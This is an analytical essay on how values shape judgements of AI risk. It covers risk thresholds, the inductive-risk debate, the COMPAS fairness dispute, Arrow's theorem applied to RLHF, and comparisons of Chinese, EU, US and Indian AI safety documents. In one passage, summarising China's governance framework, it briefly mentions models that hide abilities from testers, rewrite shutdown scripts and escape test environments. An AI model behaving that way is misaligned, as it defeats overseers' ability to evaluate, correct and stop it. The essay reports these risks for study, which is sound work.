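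The formula can also be used in reverse, to work out from a risk limit how much worse a wrongful release is taken to be than a wrongful block. A regulator that blocks anything with more than a one in 1,000 chance of disaster is acting as if a wrongful release were 999 times as bad as a wrongful block. If it tolerates one in 50 for a similar system with similar benefits, its critics can fairly call it inconsistent. On this reading, the aviation limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight-hours implies that a crash is about a billion times as bad as a lost hour of flying. That ratio looks extreme, but the formula considers only releasing or blocking, and an aircraft maker can usually fix the fault instead. When a fix is cheap, a regulator can reasonably insist on a much lower risk.

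Often the evidence supports only a range, such as a probability between 0.5 and 6 percent. The first society could use the midpoint, 3.25 percent, and release the system. If it guarded against the worst case instead, it would compare the highest expected loss from releasing, 0.06 × 20 = 1.2, with the highest from blocking, 0.995 × 1 = 0.995, and block the system. The evidence and the ratio of losses are the same, and only the degree of caution differs. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (2026) concludes that values are inescapable when uncertainty limits a society's ability to compare policies.

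*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) describes a dispute over Amazon's face-recognition software, Rekognition, that was partly about where to set such a threshold. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used the software to compare members of Congress with a collection of arrest photos. It reported false matches, 40 percent of them involving people of colour, and concluded that the software was unsafe for uses such as policing. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommended for high-risk uses like this. A lower threshold produces more false matches and fewer missed ones. Part of the dispute was factual, because the ACLU had not explained in detail how it built its photo collection. But facts about the photos could not settle how many innocent people the police may stop for each suspect they find.

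### Whether scientists can leave the decision to others

The threshold formula assumes that someone can supply *p* without making a value choice. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that scientists can't avoid such choices. Evidence never completely verifies a hypothesis, so they have to decide when it is strong enough, and that depends on how bad a mistake would be. For example, people want much more certainty that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles is sound. Rudner's reasoning is now known as the argument from inductive risk, after the philosopher Carl Hempel's later term for the chance of being wrong.

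Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, replied that scientists should state the probabilities of hypotheses and let other people decide what to do, rather than accept or reject the hypotheses themselves. Suppose tests make it very likely, though not certain, that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. That may be good enough for a vet inoculating pet monkeys but not for a doctor inoculating children. A scientist who only declares the batch safe or unsafe will fail one of them, whereas both can use a probability. By the same reasoning, an auditor could give both of the societies above the same estimate and leave each to apply its own threshold.

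Rudner had anticipated this reply. He wrote that a scientist who announces a probability of 2 percent is accepting the hypothesis that it is 2 percent, which also requires a value judgement. Jeffrey answered that scientists should not accept hypotheses about probabilities, just as they should not accept any others. He admitted that his view lacked a satisfactory theory of probability and did not resemble ordinary science, whose textbooks list laws without giving their probabilities. He thought these difficulties might refute his own theory but would not make Rudner's tenable.

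The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Objectivity* describes another defence, from Isaac Levi. Levi argues that scientists who join a profession commit themselves to its standards of inference, such as rejecting a hypothesis when a result passes the 5 percent significance test, and so have no room for personal moral judgement. Auditors apply technical standards in a similar way, but this only moves the value choice from the individual to whoever wrote the standard.

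Douglas (2000) made the most damaging objection to Jeffrey in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*, arguing that values enter before there is any probability to report. Her main example is a 1978 study in which toxicologists at Dow Chemical gave rats dioxin for two years and then looked for liver tumours. Regulators relied heavily on the study. Pathologists examined the same slides of female rats' livers three times, in 1978, in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency, and in 1990 at the paper industry's request, and counted a different number of tumours each time. The seven experts in 1990 could not agree on how to classify the slides, so they decided by majority vote. Maine relaxed its dioxin rules after the new count.

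A pathologist who calls every doubtful slide a tumour will tend to overstate the danger, which protects the public at industry's expense, while calling every doubtful slide harmless does the opposite. Hiding the dose from the pathologists might have spread these errors evenly, but higher doses also caused visible liver damage, so the pathologists could tell which slides came from high-dose rats. The study also had only 50 female rats at each dose, too few to detect a one-percentage-point rise in cancer, so countries had to choose what to assume about very low doses. Some assumed that dioxin is harmless below a certain dose, and they set limits about 100 times higher than countries, such as the United States, that assumed no such cut-off.

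Raters of AI outputs face the same problem as the pathologists. If 15 of a chatbot's 1,000 answers are clearly harmful and another 10 are doubtful, the harm rate is 1.5 or 2.5 percent, depending on whether the raters' instructions count the doubtful ones as harmful. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) also finds inductive risk in the conclusions people draw from machine-learning benchmarks. In its example, researchers tested how well models could predict people's life outcomes. Wrongly concluding that these outcomes are hard to predict could lead governments to pass up useful policies. The opposite mistake could lead governments to trust algorithms that fail the people they were meant to help.

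Douglas shows that a reported probability is rarely free of value choices, but much of Jeffrey's proposal still holds. The chatbot's auditor can publish both 1.5 and 2.5 percent and explain which instruction produces which figure. Each society can then use the figure that fits its view of the two mistakes. This works less well when an audit involves dozens of such choices, because the auditor cannot publish every combination and has to judge which ones matter enough to report.

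### The COMPAS dispute

Auditors may also reach opposite conclusions by using two reasonable measures of the same quality. The best-known case involves COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 for their risk of reoffending. For *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014 and checked who was arrested again within two years. It treated any score above "low" as a prediction that the person would reoffend.

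| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Share with a new arrest (base rate) | 51% | 39% |
| Share flagged, among people with no new arrest (false positive rate) | 45% | 23% |
| Share not flagged, among people with a new arrest (false negative rate) | 28% | 48% |
| Share with a new arrest, among people flagged (positive predictive value) | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica considered the tool biased because black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to get a higher-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, pointed to the last row, where the figures are close, so a higher-risk label meant about the same thing for both groups. An earlier Northpointe study had also found that COMPAS ranked people by risk about equally well in each group, with accuracy scores of 69 percent for white defendants and 67 percent for black ones.

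*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a data-processing mistake had raised the overall reoffending rate in the dataset from 36.2 to 45.1 percent. The mistake inflated the positive predictive values but had little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so correcting it did not settle the dispute.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides' measures could not both have come out equal. The proof needs only a few lines. Let *p* be a group's base rate, TPR the share of reoffenders that the tool flags (one minus the false negative rate), FPR the false positive rate and PPV the positive predictive value. As shares of the whole group:

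1. People whom the tool correctly flags make up *p* × TPR.
2. People whom it wrongly flags make up (1 − *p*) × FPR.
3. By the definition of PPV, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrongly flagged people for each correctly flagged one.
4. So (1 − *p*) × FPR = *p* × TPR × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
5. Dividing by (1 − *p*) gives FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × TPR.

If two groups have the same PPV and the same TPR but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ. For example, suppose a tool has a PPV and a TPR of 0.8 in each of two groups of 1,000 people. In the first group, 500 people reoffend, and the tool flags 400 of them. Those 400 are 80 percent of everyone it flags, so it also flags 100 of the 500 who don't reoffend, a false positive rate of 20 percent. In the second group, 200 people reoffend. The tool flags 160 of them and 40 of the 800 others, a false positive rate of 5 percent.

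ProPublica's counts fit the identity exactly, as any counts must. The black false positive rate is 1.9 times the white one, which is the product of three factors: 1.63 from the difference in base rates, 1.38 from the higher share of black reoffenders whom COMPAS correctly flagged, and 0.85 from the slightly higher PPV for black defendants. The size of the gap therefore depended on more than the base rates. But with equal PPVs, Northpointe could have equalised the false positive rates only by correctly flagging a much smaller share of black reoffenders than of white ones.

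The conflict also does not depend on where the tool draws the line between low and high risk. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result for tools that give each person a probability. The first of its three conditions is calibration, which means that of the people in either group with a score of 30 percent, for example, 30 percent reoffend. The second is that reoffenders have the same average score, *y*, in both groups, and the third is that people who do not reoffend have the same average score, *x*, in both groups. Calibration makes a group's average score equal its base rate, *p*, so *p* × *y* + (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p*, which rearranges to (1 − *p*) × *x* = *p* × (1 − *y*). If *y* is below 1, *x* and *y* together determine *p*, so both groups must have the same base rate. If *y* is 1, *x* must be 0,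 and the tool predicts perfectly.

### Living with unequal measures

If approximate equality is enough, a more accurate tool can make the conflict small enough to ignore. If PPV and TPR both rise from 0.8 to 0.95 in the example above, the false positive rates fall from 20 and 5 percent to 5 and 1.25 percent. The gap shrinks from 15 percentage points to less than 4, and fewer people in both groups are wrongly flagged. But Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a tool can come close to meeting all three of their conditions only if it predicts almost perfectly or the base rates are almost equal. COMPAS was far from perfect, since it was right about 61 percent of the time, and the base rates of 51 and 39 percent were not very close.

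The recorded base rates may also be misleading, because ProPublica counted new arrests rather than new crimes. If the police are quicker to arrest black people for the same conduct, the true base rates could be closer together than the recorded ones, and some of the conflict would come from the data. Better information about who commits crimes might then reduce the conflict, though such information is hard to get.

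Another reply is that some measures deserve more weight than others. ProPublica wrote in its answer to Northpointe that the tool looks different to the judges who use it than to the defendants it wrongly labels. A judge wants to know what share of flagged people will reoffend, which is the PPV. A defendant who won't reoffend cares about the chance of being wrongly flagged, which is the false positive rate. A defender of COMPAS can answer that equalising the false positive rates would require different standards for the two groups, so some people would go free while others who posed less risk stayed in jail.

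Chouldechova's argument about unequal harm applies where a high score brings a stricter penalty. But some courts use risk scores to decide who gets extra support, in which case a false positive may be a benefit. Chouldechova also cites estimates that missing a reoffender is between 2.6 and more than 15 times as bad as wrongly flagging someone. By the threshold formula, a ratio of 2.6 would justify flagging anyone whose risk exceeds 28 percent, and a ratio of 15 would lower that threshold to 6 percent.

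Kleinberg and colleagues decline to recommend a way to resolve the conflict, but their theorem does not imply that all ways are equally good. A tool that does worse than another on every measure for every group is the worse choice, and a tool's purpose can make one measure far more important than the rest. But a committee writing a standard on bias in AI, as European bodies have been doing, cannot require every measure to be equal across groups. It has to choose among the measures or leave that choice to whoever applies the standard.

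### Three societies and three rules

Combining the preferences of several societies raises a different problem, which the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in the eighteenth century. Suppose three societies must agree whether to ban a powerful kind of AI system, license it, or only require developers to disclose what it can do. The first society is cautious and ranks the options ban, licence, disclosure. The second prefers moderate regulation and ranks them licence, disclosure, ban. The third wants an open market but thinks licences would hand it to a few large firms, so it ranks them disclosure, ban, licence.

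The ban beats the licence, the licence beats disclosure, and disclosure beats the ban, all by two votes to one. Each society has a consistent ranking, but the majority's preferences form a circle, called a Condorcet cycle. Whoever sets the order of the votes can therefore choose the outcome, because the option left out of the first vote wins the second. For example, if the first vote is between the ban and the licence, the ban wins and then loses to disclosure. More evidence about the technology would help only if it changed one of the rankings.

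In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow showed that the trouble is not peculiar to majority voting. He considered every possible rule for turning individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking, and proved that none can meet all of these conditions:

- The rule works for any combination of individual rankings.
- It always produces a complete and consistent ranking, with no cycles.
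- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two, and not on what they think of a third. Arrow called this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.
- No individual is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail whatever the others want.

The three societies illustrate the core of the proof. Suppose that the first two get their way whenever they agree, as under majority voting. Both prefer the licence to disclosure, so the licence ranks above disclosure. Only the first society prefers the ban to disclosure, so if the ban ranks above disclosure, the first society has prevailed alone. Otherwise, disclosure ranks at least level with the ban, so the licence must rank above the ban too. Only the second society prefers the licence to the ban, so the second has then prevailed alone.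 Because of independence, whichever society prevails alone will do so on that pair of options whatever anyone thinks of the third, and a similar argument extends its power to every pair. The full proof begins with all the voters, whose unanimous preference must prevail, and shrinks the group in the same way until only a dictator remains.

### Which condition to give up

Majority voting does not guarantee consistency, since it can produce a cycle. It avoids cycles if the options lie on a line from strict to loose and each society likes an option less the further it is from its favourite. The third society would then rank the licence above the ban, and the licence would beat both alternatives. Relying on such an ordering means no longer requiring the rule to work for every combination of rankings. That is reasonable when the parties disagree only about how strict to be, but less so when they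 also disagree about which harms count, because their preferences may then not fit on a single line.

Borda's rule, which gives an option one point for each rival that a voter places below it, does not satisfy independence. Suppose three societies rank the options ban, licence, disclosure and two rank them licence, disclosure, ban. With two points for a first place and one for a second, the licence gets 7 points, the ban 6 and disclosure 2. The licence wins, although three of the five societies prefer the ban. If disclosure, which no society ranks first, drops out, the ban beats the licence by 3 points to 2. The winner changes even though no society has changed how it ranks the ban against the licence.

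Delegating every decision to one government or company violates the condition against dictators. A founding text that permanently fixes the ranking can override a unanimous preference. Drawing lots violates the requirement that a given set of preferences always produce the same ranking.

Economists most often get around Arrow's theorem by dropping its assumption that rankings are the only information available. If societies could report how strongly they prefer one rule to another, someone could add up the scores. But this requires a common scale for different societies' preferences, which may not exist if their values are incommensurable. Societies would also have a reason to exaggerate the strength of their preferences.

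Societies can avoid Arrow's theorem by keeping separate rules, as long as the system's effects stay within borders. Where they need a common rule, some ways around the theorem are more attractive than others. Most people would rather accept an occasional cycle in the collective ranking, and some way of breaking it, than a permanent dictator.

### Voting rules inside AI models

AI developers already combine preferences, often without describing it that way. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers from a model. Developers train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then adjust the first model to produce answers that the second scores highly. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) compares this to a "hidden ballot box". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that the people comparing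 answers may be an unrepresentative group of contractors.

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that with unlimited data and a separate score for each answer, the usual training method ranks answers exactly as Borda's rule does. It therefore favours answers that most people find acceptable over those that some love and others hate. Many developers, however, first replace the individual judgements on each pair of answers with the majority's verdict. The method then follows Copeland's rule, which ranks answers by how many pairwise contests they win. In the example with five societies, Borda's rule selects the licence and Copeland's selects the ban, so a step that looks like routine data cleaning can change the result.

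Training can also break conditions that Borda's rule satisfies. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that when scores must be a weighted sum of an answer's features, the method can give the lower score to the answer that every annotator prefers. Adding paraphrases of one answer can also change the scores of the others. Developers can correct for this by giving near-duplicates less weight, but they have to choose how to measure similarity.

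Condorcet cycles can also occur in annotators' preferences. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports two results from 2025. Liu and colleagues proved that, under general assumptions about preferences, a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of annotators grows. Xiao and colleagues proved that RLHF respects majority preferences if a single annotator labels each comparison. A cycle among many possible answers need not include the best ones, so the first result is less alarming than it sounds. Surveys would be needed to find out how often real disagreements about AI form cycles.

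Where there is a cycle, a model can give different people different answers. Nash learning from human feedback is designed to find a mixture of answers that no other mixture would beat in a majority vote. For the three societies, that mixture would use each rule a third of the time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that a single model can, in its expected effects, match a procedure that picks one person at random and follows that person's preferences. Such mixtures may suit a chatbot that answers millions of questions, but three governments are unlikely to decide at random whether to ban a technology.

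Getting more feedback from each person helps to some extent. One comparison per person cannot distinguish a population that hardly cares from one that splits evenly between strong opposing views. According to Halpern and colleagues, two comparisons per person can, under mild conditions, be enough to tell them apart. But a developer who knew exactly how strongly everyone felt would still have to decide how to combine their preferences. Suppose one answer is worth 2 to everyone, while another is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, so a developer who adds up the values will be indifferent. One who multiplies them, which gives more weight to the people who do worst, will prefer the first answer. There are good moral arguments for protecting those people, and the arguments may well be right, but more data about preferences would not replace them.

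## What governments' own documents count as safe

Anyone who wants to combine several societies' preferences about AI first has to know what those preferences are. Governments have recorded many of theirs in standards, laws, procurement rules and summit declarations. These texts are good evidence of which harms a government officially recognizes and whom it has committed to protecting, but weaker evidence of how officials apply the wording or whether they mean it.

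### China's test for chatbots

The Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. It covers services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public, and mainly targets those that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The standard is formally a recommendation, but it supports a requirement to file any model with the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, before launching it to the Chinese public.

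The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. The first eight are grouped as content that violates "socialist core values". They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image and undermining national unity, as well as promoting terrorism, ethnic hatred or pornography. The next three groups cover nine kinds of discrimination, five commercial violations such as infringing copyright, and seven harms to individuals, such as defamation and invasion of privacy. The last two risks are grossly inaccurate answers and unhelpful answers in services such as medical advice. The list protects the political system first, and then users, businesses and people whom the model describes. It does not name weapons of mass destruction or loss of human control, although one item covers any other content that Chinese law prohibits.

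To test for these risks, a company builds a bank of at least 2,000 questions likely to draw out bad answers, and updates it every month. The bank needs at least 50 questions for each of the 17 risks in the first two groups and 20 for each of the other 14, which leaves 870 whose subjects the company can choose. The model passes if at least 90 percent of the sampled answers are free of all 31 risks. Two more banks of at least 500 questions each test refusals, one with questions the model should refuse and the other with questions it should answer. The second includes questions about China's political system, beliefs and heroic martyrs, so a developer cannot pass just by making the model avoid politics.

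This is a fairly ordinary measurement, with stated criteria, a sample and a threshold, much like the hypothetical audit of three countries above. The value choices are in the list of risks and the 90 percent threshold. But the pass mark counts every kind of bad answer equally. If testers sampled evenly from a bank of 2,000 questions, 50 of them on subversion, a model that failed every subversion question would lose only 2.5 percentage points. The CAC seems unlikely to accept such a model, so some of the weighing probably happens during the filing, outside the written test. Each company also writes its own questions, so a score of 95 percent at one company and 92 percent at another may be weak evidence of which model is safer, even by the standard's own criteria.

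China's other main text, TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), is broader and not binding. It is the third annual version of a catalogue of risks and countermeasures. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, also administers the generative AI standard. It wrote the framework under the CAC's guidance, according to Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Wen Yuheng, a Chinese law scholar interviewed in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026), describes the framework as a benchmark that regulators may follow.

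The framework calls for prompt action on risks to citizens' rights, the public interest, national security and human survival. It describes models that hide their abilities from testers, rewrite shutdown scripts to keep running, and break out of test environments into real computer systems. It also warns that AI may speed up its own improvement beyond what people can foresee, and states that AI must always remain under human control.

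A reader in Washington would recognise most of that list, but not the entry on supply chains, which accuses "certain countries" of maliciously using export controls to cut off chips, software and services. The framework treats such controls as a danger to AI, but the United States, which it does not name, defends its chip controls as a way to protect its own security.

### Fundamental rights in the European Union

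The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets out to protect health, safety and the fundamental rights in the EU's Charter, including democracy, the rule of law and the environment. Its strictest rules ban certain uses outright. The original list, in force since February 2025, has eight entries:

- manipulating people, or deceiving them, into seriously harmful decisions
- exploiting someone's age, disability or poverty to the same end
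- social scoring that leads to unjustified or disproportionate treatment
- predicting that someone will commit a crime from a personality profile alone
- scraping facial images from the internet or security cameras to build recognition databases
- inferring emotions at work or in school, except for medical or safety reasons
- using biometric data to infer a person's race, politics, religion or sexual orientation
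- identifying people in public places by live facial recognition for police work, with exceptions

China's standard mostly covers what a model may output, whereas these bans mostly cover what people may do to one another with AI. Several of them also restrain the state. They protect people whom a system watches, scores or manipulates, and who may never have chosen to use it.

That protection has limits. Police may use live facial recognition to look for kidnapping victims, prevent an imminent terrorist attack or find suspects in serious crimes, and the Act does not apply to systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. European legislators chose these exceptions by weighing privacy against security, and someone who shares both values could easily have chosen different ones.

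The Act also regulates "high-risk" systems that it does not ban, such as those that select job applicants. Their makers must reduce the remaining risk to an "acceptable" level, a word that the European standards bodies discussed below have had to interpret. Some organisations that use these systems must also assess the effect on fundamental rights. *Pluralism in AI Governance* (Wa Nkongolo, 2026), a comparison of six jurisdictions, says that this assessment makes human dignity "a regulatory threshold". That would be an unusual threshold, because dignity cannot be measured. An auditor can count how many people a scoring system denied a benefit, but deciding whether the denials were disproportionate takes judgement.

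### A dispute inside the United States

American presidents have disagreed about AI's harms almost as sharply as different governments have. Joe Biden's executive order of October 2023 treated discrimination by algorithms as a danger of AI and directed federal agencies to act against it. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In July he signed another order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which treats some efforts to correct for discrimination as a danger.

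The July order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means giving accurate answers to factual questions and admitting uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not slanting answers towards dogmas such as diversity, equity and inclusion. A developer may still build in partisan judgements if the user asks for them or can readily see them. One of the order's examples is an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes and America's founders. The order protects the agencies, and the citizens who depend on them, from false or slanted answers. It doesn't regulate the private market, so a company can sell one model to the government and a different one to everybody else.

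In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to write the principles into contracts. Its guidance relies largely on documents that vendors supply and on complaints from users. A new executive order the same month targeted state AI laws. It singled out a 2024 Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, on the grounds that the law might force models to produce false results.

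Suppose a hiring model predicts job performance from past records and recommends fewer women than men. A supporter of the Colorado law would see the gap itself as the harm, particularly if the records reflect past discrimination. A supporter of the order may answer that changing the scores to close the gap makes them less true. An audit could measure both the gap and how much accuracy the model would lose if the company closed it. As in the COMPAS dispute, the two sides might accept both figures and still disagree about which one shows a defect.

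The order's demand for truth is easier to audit than its demand for neutrality. A tester can check historical records to see whether a model has a pope's sex right. But the order lists "systemic racism" among the concepts of the ideology it opposes, while many social scientists use the term for something they believe they have measured. A tester who has to decide whether an answer about systemic racism is factual or dogmatic therefore has to judge the original political dispute.

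The administration's interest in testing extends beyond politics. Trump signed an order in June 2026 that asks developers to give the government up to 30 days' access to frontier models before release, according to *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026), an opinion article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. The scheme is voluntary, focuses on cybersecurity and rejects compulsory licensing.

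The Chinese standard, the EU's Act and the July 2025 order would treat the same behaviour very differently:

| Behaviour | China's generative AI standard | EU AI Act | US order on federal purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot, when asked, argues for Taiwan's independence | Listed as a risk (separatism) | Not banned | Allowed, because the user asked |
| An employer's software infers workers' moods | Outside its scope | Banned, with medical and safety exceptions | Outside its scope |
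| A chatbot's hidden instructions favour diversity policies | Not named | Not banned | Breaches the neutrality principle |
| A chatbot explains how to make a nerve agent | Not named, though the item on illegal content may apply | Not on the list of bans, but the most capable models carry extra duties | Outside its scope |

The table is better evidence of what each government thought needed a special rule for AI than of what it permits, because other laws may cover what a document omits. For example, the gap in the last row does not mean that the US government accepts nerve agents.

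### Countries that put access first

For some governments, the most pressing danger is going without AI. According to GCSP's article, India and many countries in the Global South are most concerned with who gets access to frontier models and on what terms. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 include the principle that, other things being equal, responsible innovation should take priority over cautionary restraint. They advise relying on existing laws for now instead of passing a general AI act, and support cheap computing power for Indian researchers and start-ups. They also list harms, including deepfakes that target women, discrimination, threats to national security and loss of control, but call for risk assessment that reflects evidence of harm in India rather than fears from other countries.

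Such a government resembles Country C in the hypothetical audit, which set a looser limit because it had few doctors and lawyers. It puts a high value on C_block in the threshold formula. This is one of the easier disagreements about tolerable risk to resolve, because much of it depends on facts about health care and income that researchers can check.

Governments in the Global South have different concerns, and access is only one of them. Wa Nkongolo describes Brazil's AI bill as based on users' rights and public participation, while South Africa's draft policy stresses digital sovereignty and resists foreign companies that extract local data. On the sovereignty view, an AI system that works perfectly can still harm a country if all the data and profits go abroad, and testing the model's answers would not detect that harm.

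### Whether China shares Western fears of catastrophe

Since 2024, several Western observers have argued that China and the West increasingly fear the same disasters. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, wrote that "China cares about the same safety risks as us." *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025) makes a more careful case, based on version 2.0 of China's framework. That version added the risk of terrorists using AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and proposed keeping sensitive data on those subjects out of training. It also called for "circuit breakers" in case people lose control of a system. Version 3.0 goes further, covering deceptive models and escapes from test environments.

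GCSP's article extends the argument to other powers. It finds four shared worries: cyberattacks, help with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and systems that escape control. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI names nearly the same four. But the article's evidence ranges from laws and draft bills to the policies of individual companies, and some of the agreements it reports are less close than they sound. For example, it reports a rough consensus that models trained with around 10²⁶ computing operations or more should get extra scrutiny, but the EU's AI Act, as adopted, presumes a systemic risk at a tenth of that.

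Alex Colville, a researcher at the China Media Project, thinks people who see convergence are misreading the Chinese texts. The Chinese word *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", and in official use it also covers the security of the party's rule. In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies signed a pledge on AI safety, which Singer took as a sign of "surprising consensus" with developers abroad. Colville points out that ten of the 17 helped draft the generative AI standard, which lists 31 risks, starting with political ones. The companies presumably understood "safety" in their pledge to include what the CAC includes.

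Sample questions, partly written by one of the main bodies that drafted the standard, give an idea of what that means in practice. According to Colville, advocacy of human rights counts in them as a possible threat to state power, and academic research or public art as a possible form of extremism. Colville also asked three Chinese chatbots to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. Models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's cultural work instead. Alibaba's Qwen3 recommended some, along with government-sponsored initiatives.

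Colville's trial used three models and a couple of questions, too few to establish how Chinese chatbots behave in general. The American government tests discussed below used far more. But the trial is a useful check on the documents, partly because the answers differed. Companies working under the same rules had apparently set different limits, which the rules alone would not have shown.

The two readings conflict less than their emphasis suggests. Sheehan and Singer write that control of politically sensitive content has been the main driver of China's binding rules, and they do not expect that to change. Colville accepts that some of the risks in the standard match international ones and that scientists are right to seek dialogue about catastrophes. Clark's sentence is the hardest to defend as written, because "the same safety risks" omits the risks China lists first.

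How much weight to give a non-binding document is still in dispute. Companies must reckon with the standard covering political risks when they file a model, but they may ignore the framework that covers loss of control. Sheehan and Singer reply that frameworks in China tend to become rules. Four months after version 1.0 of the framework appeared, TC260 published a draft plan of the standards needed to implement it, and some of those, on labelling AI-generated content, are already in force. A fair test of the convergence reading would be whether a later version of the filing standard adds questions about weapons or loss of control. An earlier TC260 document mentioned chemical and biological weapons, but a later draft dropped them, and they are not among the 31 risks.

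### A coded comparison of American and Chinese texts

To avoid selective reading, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, went through 44 government and company documents line by line in the original languages, 30 of them Chinese and 14 American. They extracted 430 passages and sorted them by the risk or governance method each discussed. For each subject, two of the researchers separately judged how far the two countries overlapped, then settled any differences by discussion. They rated the overlap "strong" if nearly all the material agreed, "moderate" if there was some agreement with important differences, and "weak" if most of it diverged.

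| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little transparency for users; poor reliability | Using AI to improve safety; bringing stakeholders together |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; lack of explainability; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing and registration; watermarks; evaluations; adversarial testing |
| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; controls on inputs; liability; pilot schemes |

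Governments' documents agree most on subjects that hardly anyone could oppose, such as making AI reliable. They agree less on how to govern AI than on what to worry about, as one would expect if general aims are easier to share than decisions about who must do what.

On dangerous capabilities, where the verdict was "moderate", both countries' texts mention chemical weapons but frame the danger differently. A Chinese state-linked institute that tests models put hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same subcategory as gambling and pornography. Biden's order framed the danger as the help a model would give someone building a weapon, beyond what they could already find on the internet. A model that repeats a dangerous passage from a public textbook would fail a test for forbidden content but might pass a test of added danger, because the passage was already available. A model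 that corrected a chemist's mistakes without using any forbidden terms could pass the first test and fail the second. So the two governments would have to agree on what to measure before they could share an audit, even for a harm they both want to prevent.

Mass persuasion is similarly ambiguous. American companies worry about models that manipulate their users. Siddiqui and colleagues found little concern about this in the Chinese texts, though China has long regulated algorithms that can sway public opinion or mobilise people. The American companies are concerned about the judgement of the person being persuaded, while China's regulation is at least partly about public order.

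Several weaknesses affect the comparison's conclusions. Siddiqui and colleagues did not calculate how often their coders agreed, so it is unclear how much the grades depend on who assigned them. Companies wrote nearly half of the Chinese passages, while the executive branch supplied 85 percent of the American ones, so the study partly compares businesses with a government. The summary of results has no entry for political content, the subject on which the Chinese standard differs most from Western texts. The documents date from April 2024 or earlier. Biden's order, which supplied much of the American material, was revoked nine months later, which removed some of the overlap on bias. A comparison of the same two countries today would probably find less agreement about discrimination and more about loss of control.

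### What governments have signed together

A joint declaration is a different kind of evidence, because each government has to accept the others' wording. China and the United States both signed the Bletchley Declaration of 2023, which acknowledged that advanced AI might cause catastrophic harm. China did not join the governments' statement at the Seoul summit in 2024, although the Chinese company Zhipu signed the companies' pledges.

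The Paris summit of February 2025 produced a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI that gave more space to access, jobs and energy use than to catastrophe. About 60 countries and organisations signed it, including China, India and the EU. The United Kingdom declined, complaining that the text was not clear enough about global governance and did too little about national security. The United States also declined, but out of hostility to regulation. Its vice-president, JD Vance, had warned the summit against excessive regulation and said that the future of AI would not be won "by hand-wringing about safety". A list of signatories would not show that the two allies had different reasons for declining.

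At the Delhi summit of February 2026, by contrast, more than 80 countries endorsed the declaration, including China and, this time, the United States and the United Kingdom. The declaration focused on wide access to AI, referred to "secure, trustworthy and robust" systems and relied on voluntary initiatives. The head of the American delegation told the summit that his country totally rejected global governance of AI. The declaration gained signatures partly because it imposed no obligations. It resembles the thin kind of agreement that critics of Rawls's overlapping consensus have in mind.

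It is even harder to judge from a text whether the signatories are sincere. For *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025) conducted dozens of interviews about the body that represents China among the world's AI safety institutes. They concluded that its leading experts appear genuinely worried about catastrophe, but that the government probably supports the body mainly to take part in global discussions. When they wrote, the body showed few signs of testing Chinese models at home. Geopolitechs' newsletter article *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* likewise suggests that much of the academic debate has had limited influence on policy.

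China released version 2.0 of its framework during a domestic cybersecurity week, not at the United Nations meetings a week later, and Sheehan and Singer infer that it was written mainly for Chinese regulators and companies. This is some indirect evidence that the government wasn't only trying to impress foreigners. The Chinese Communist Party may also have its own reason to fear loss of control, since an AI system that escaped human control would escape the party's control too. A rival government could find that fear useful in negotiations even if it didn't share the party's motive.

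### Human control, in speech and in writing

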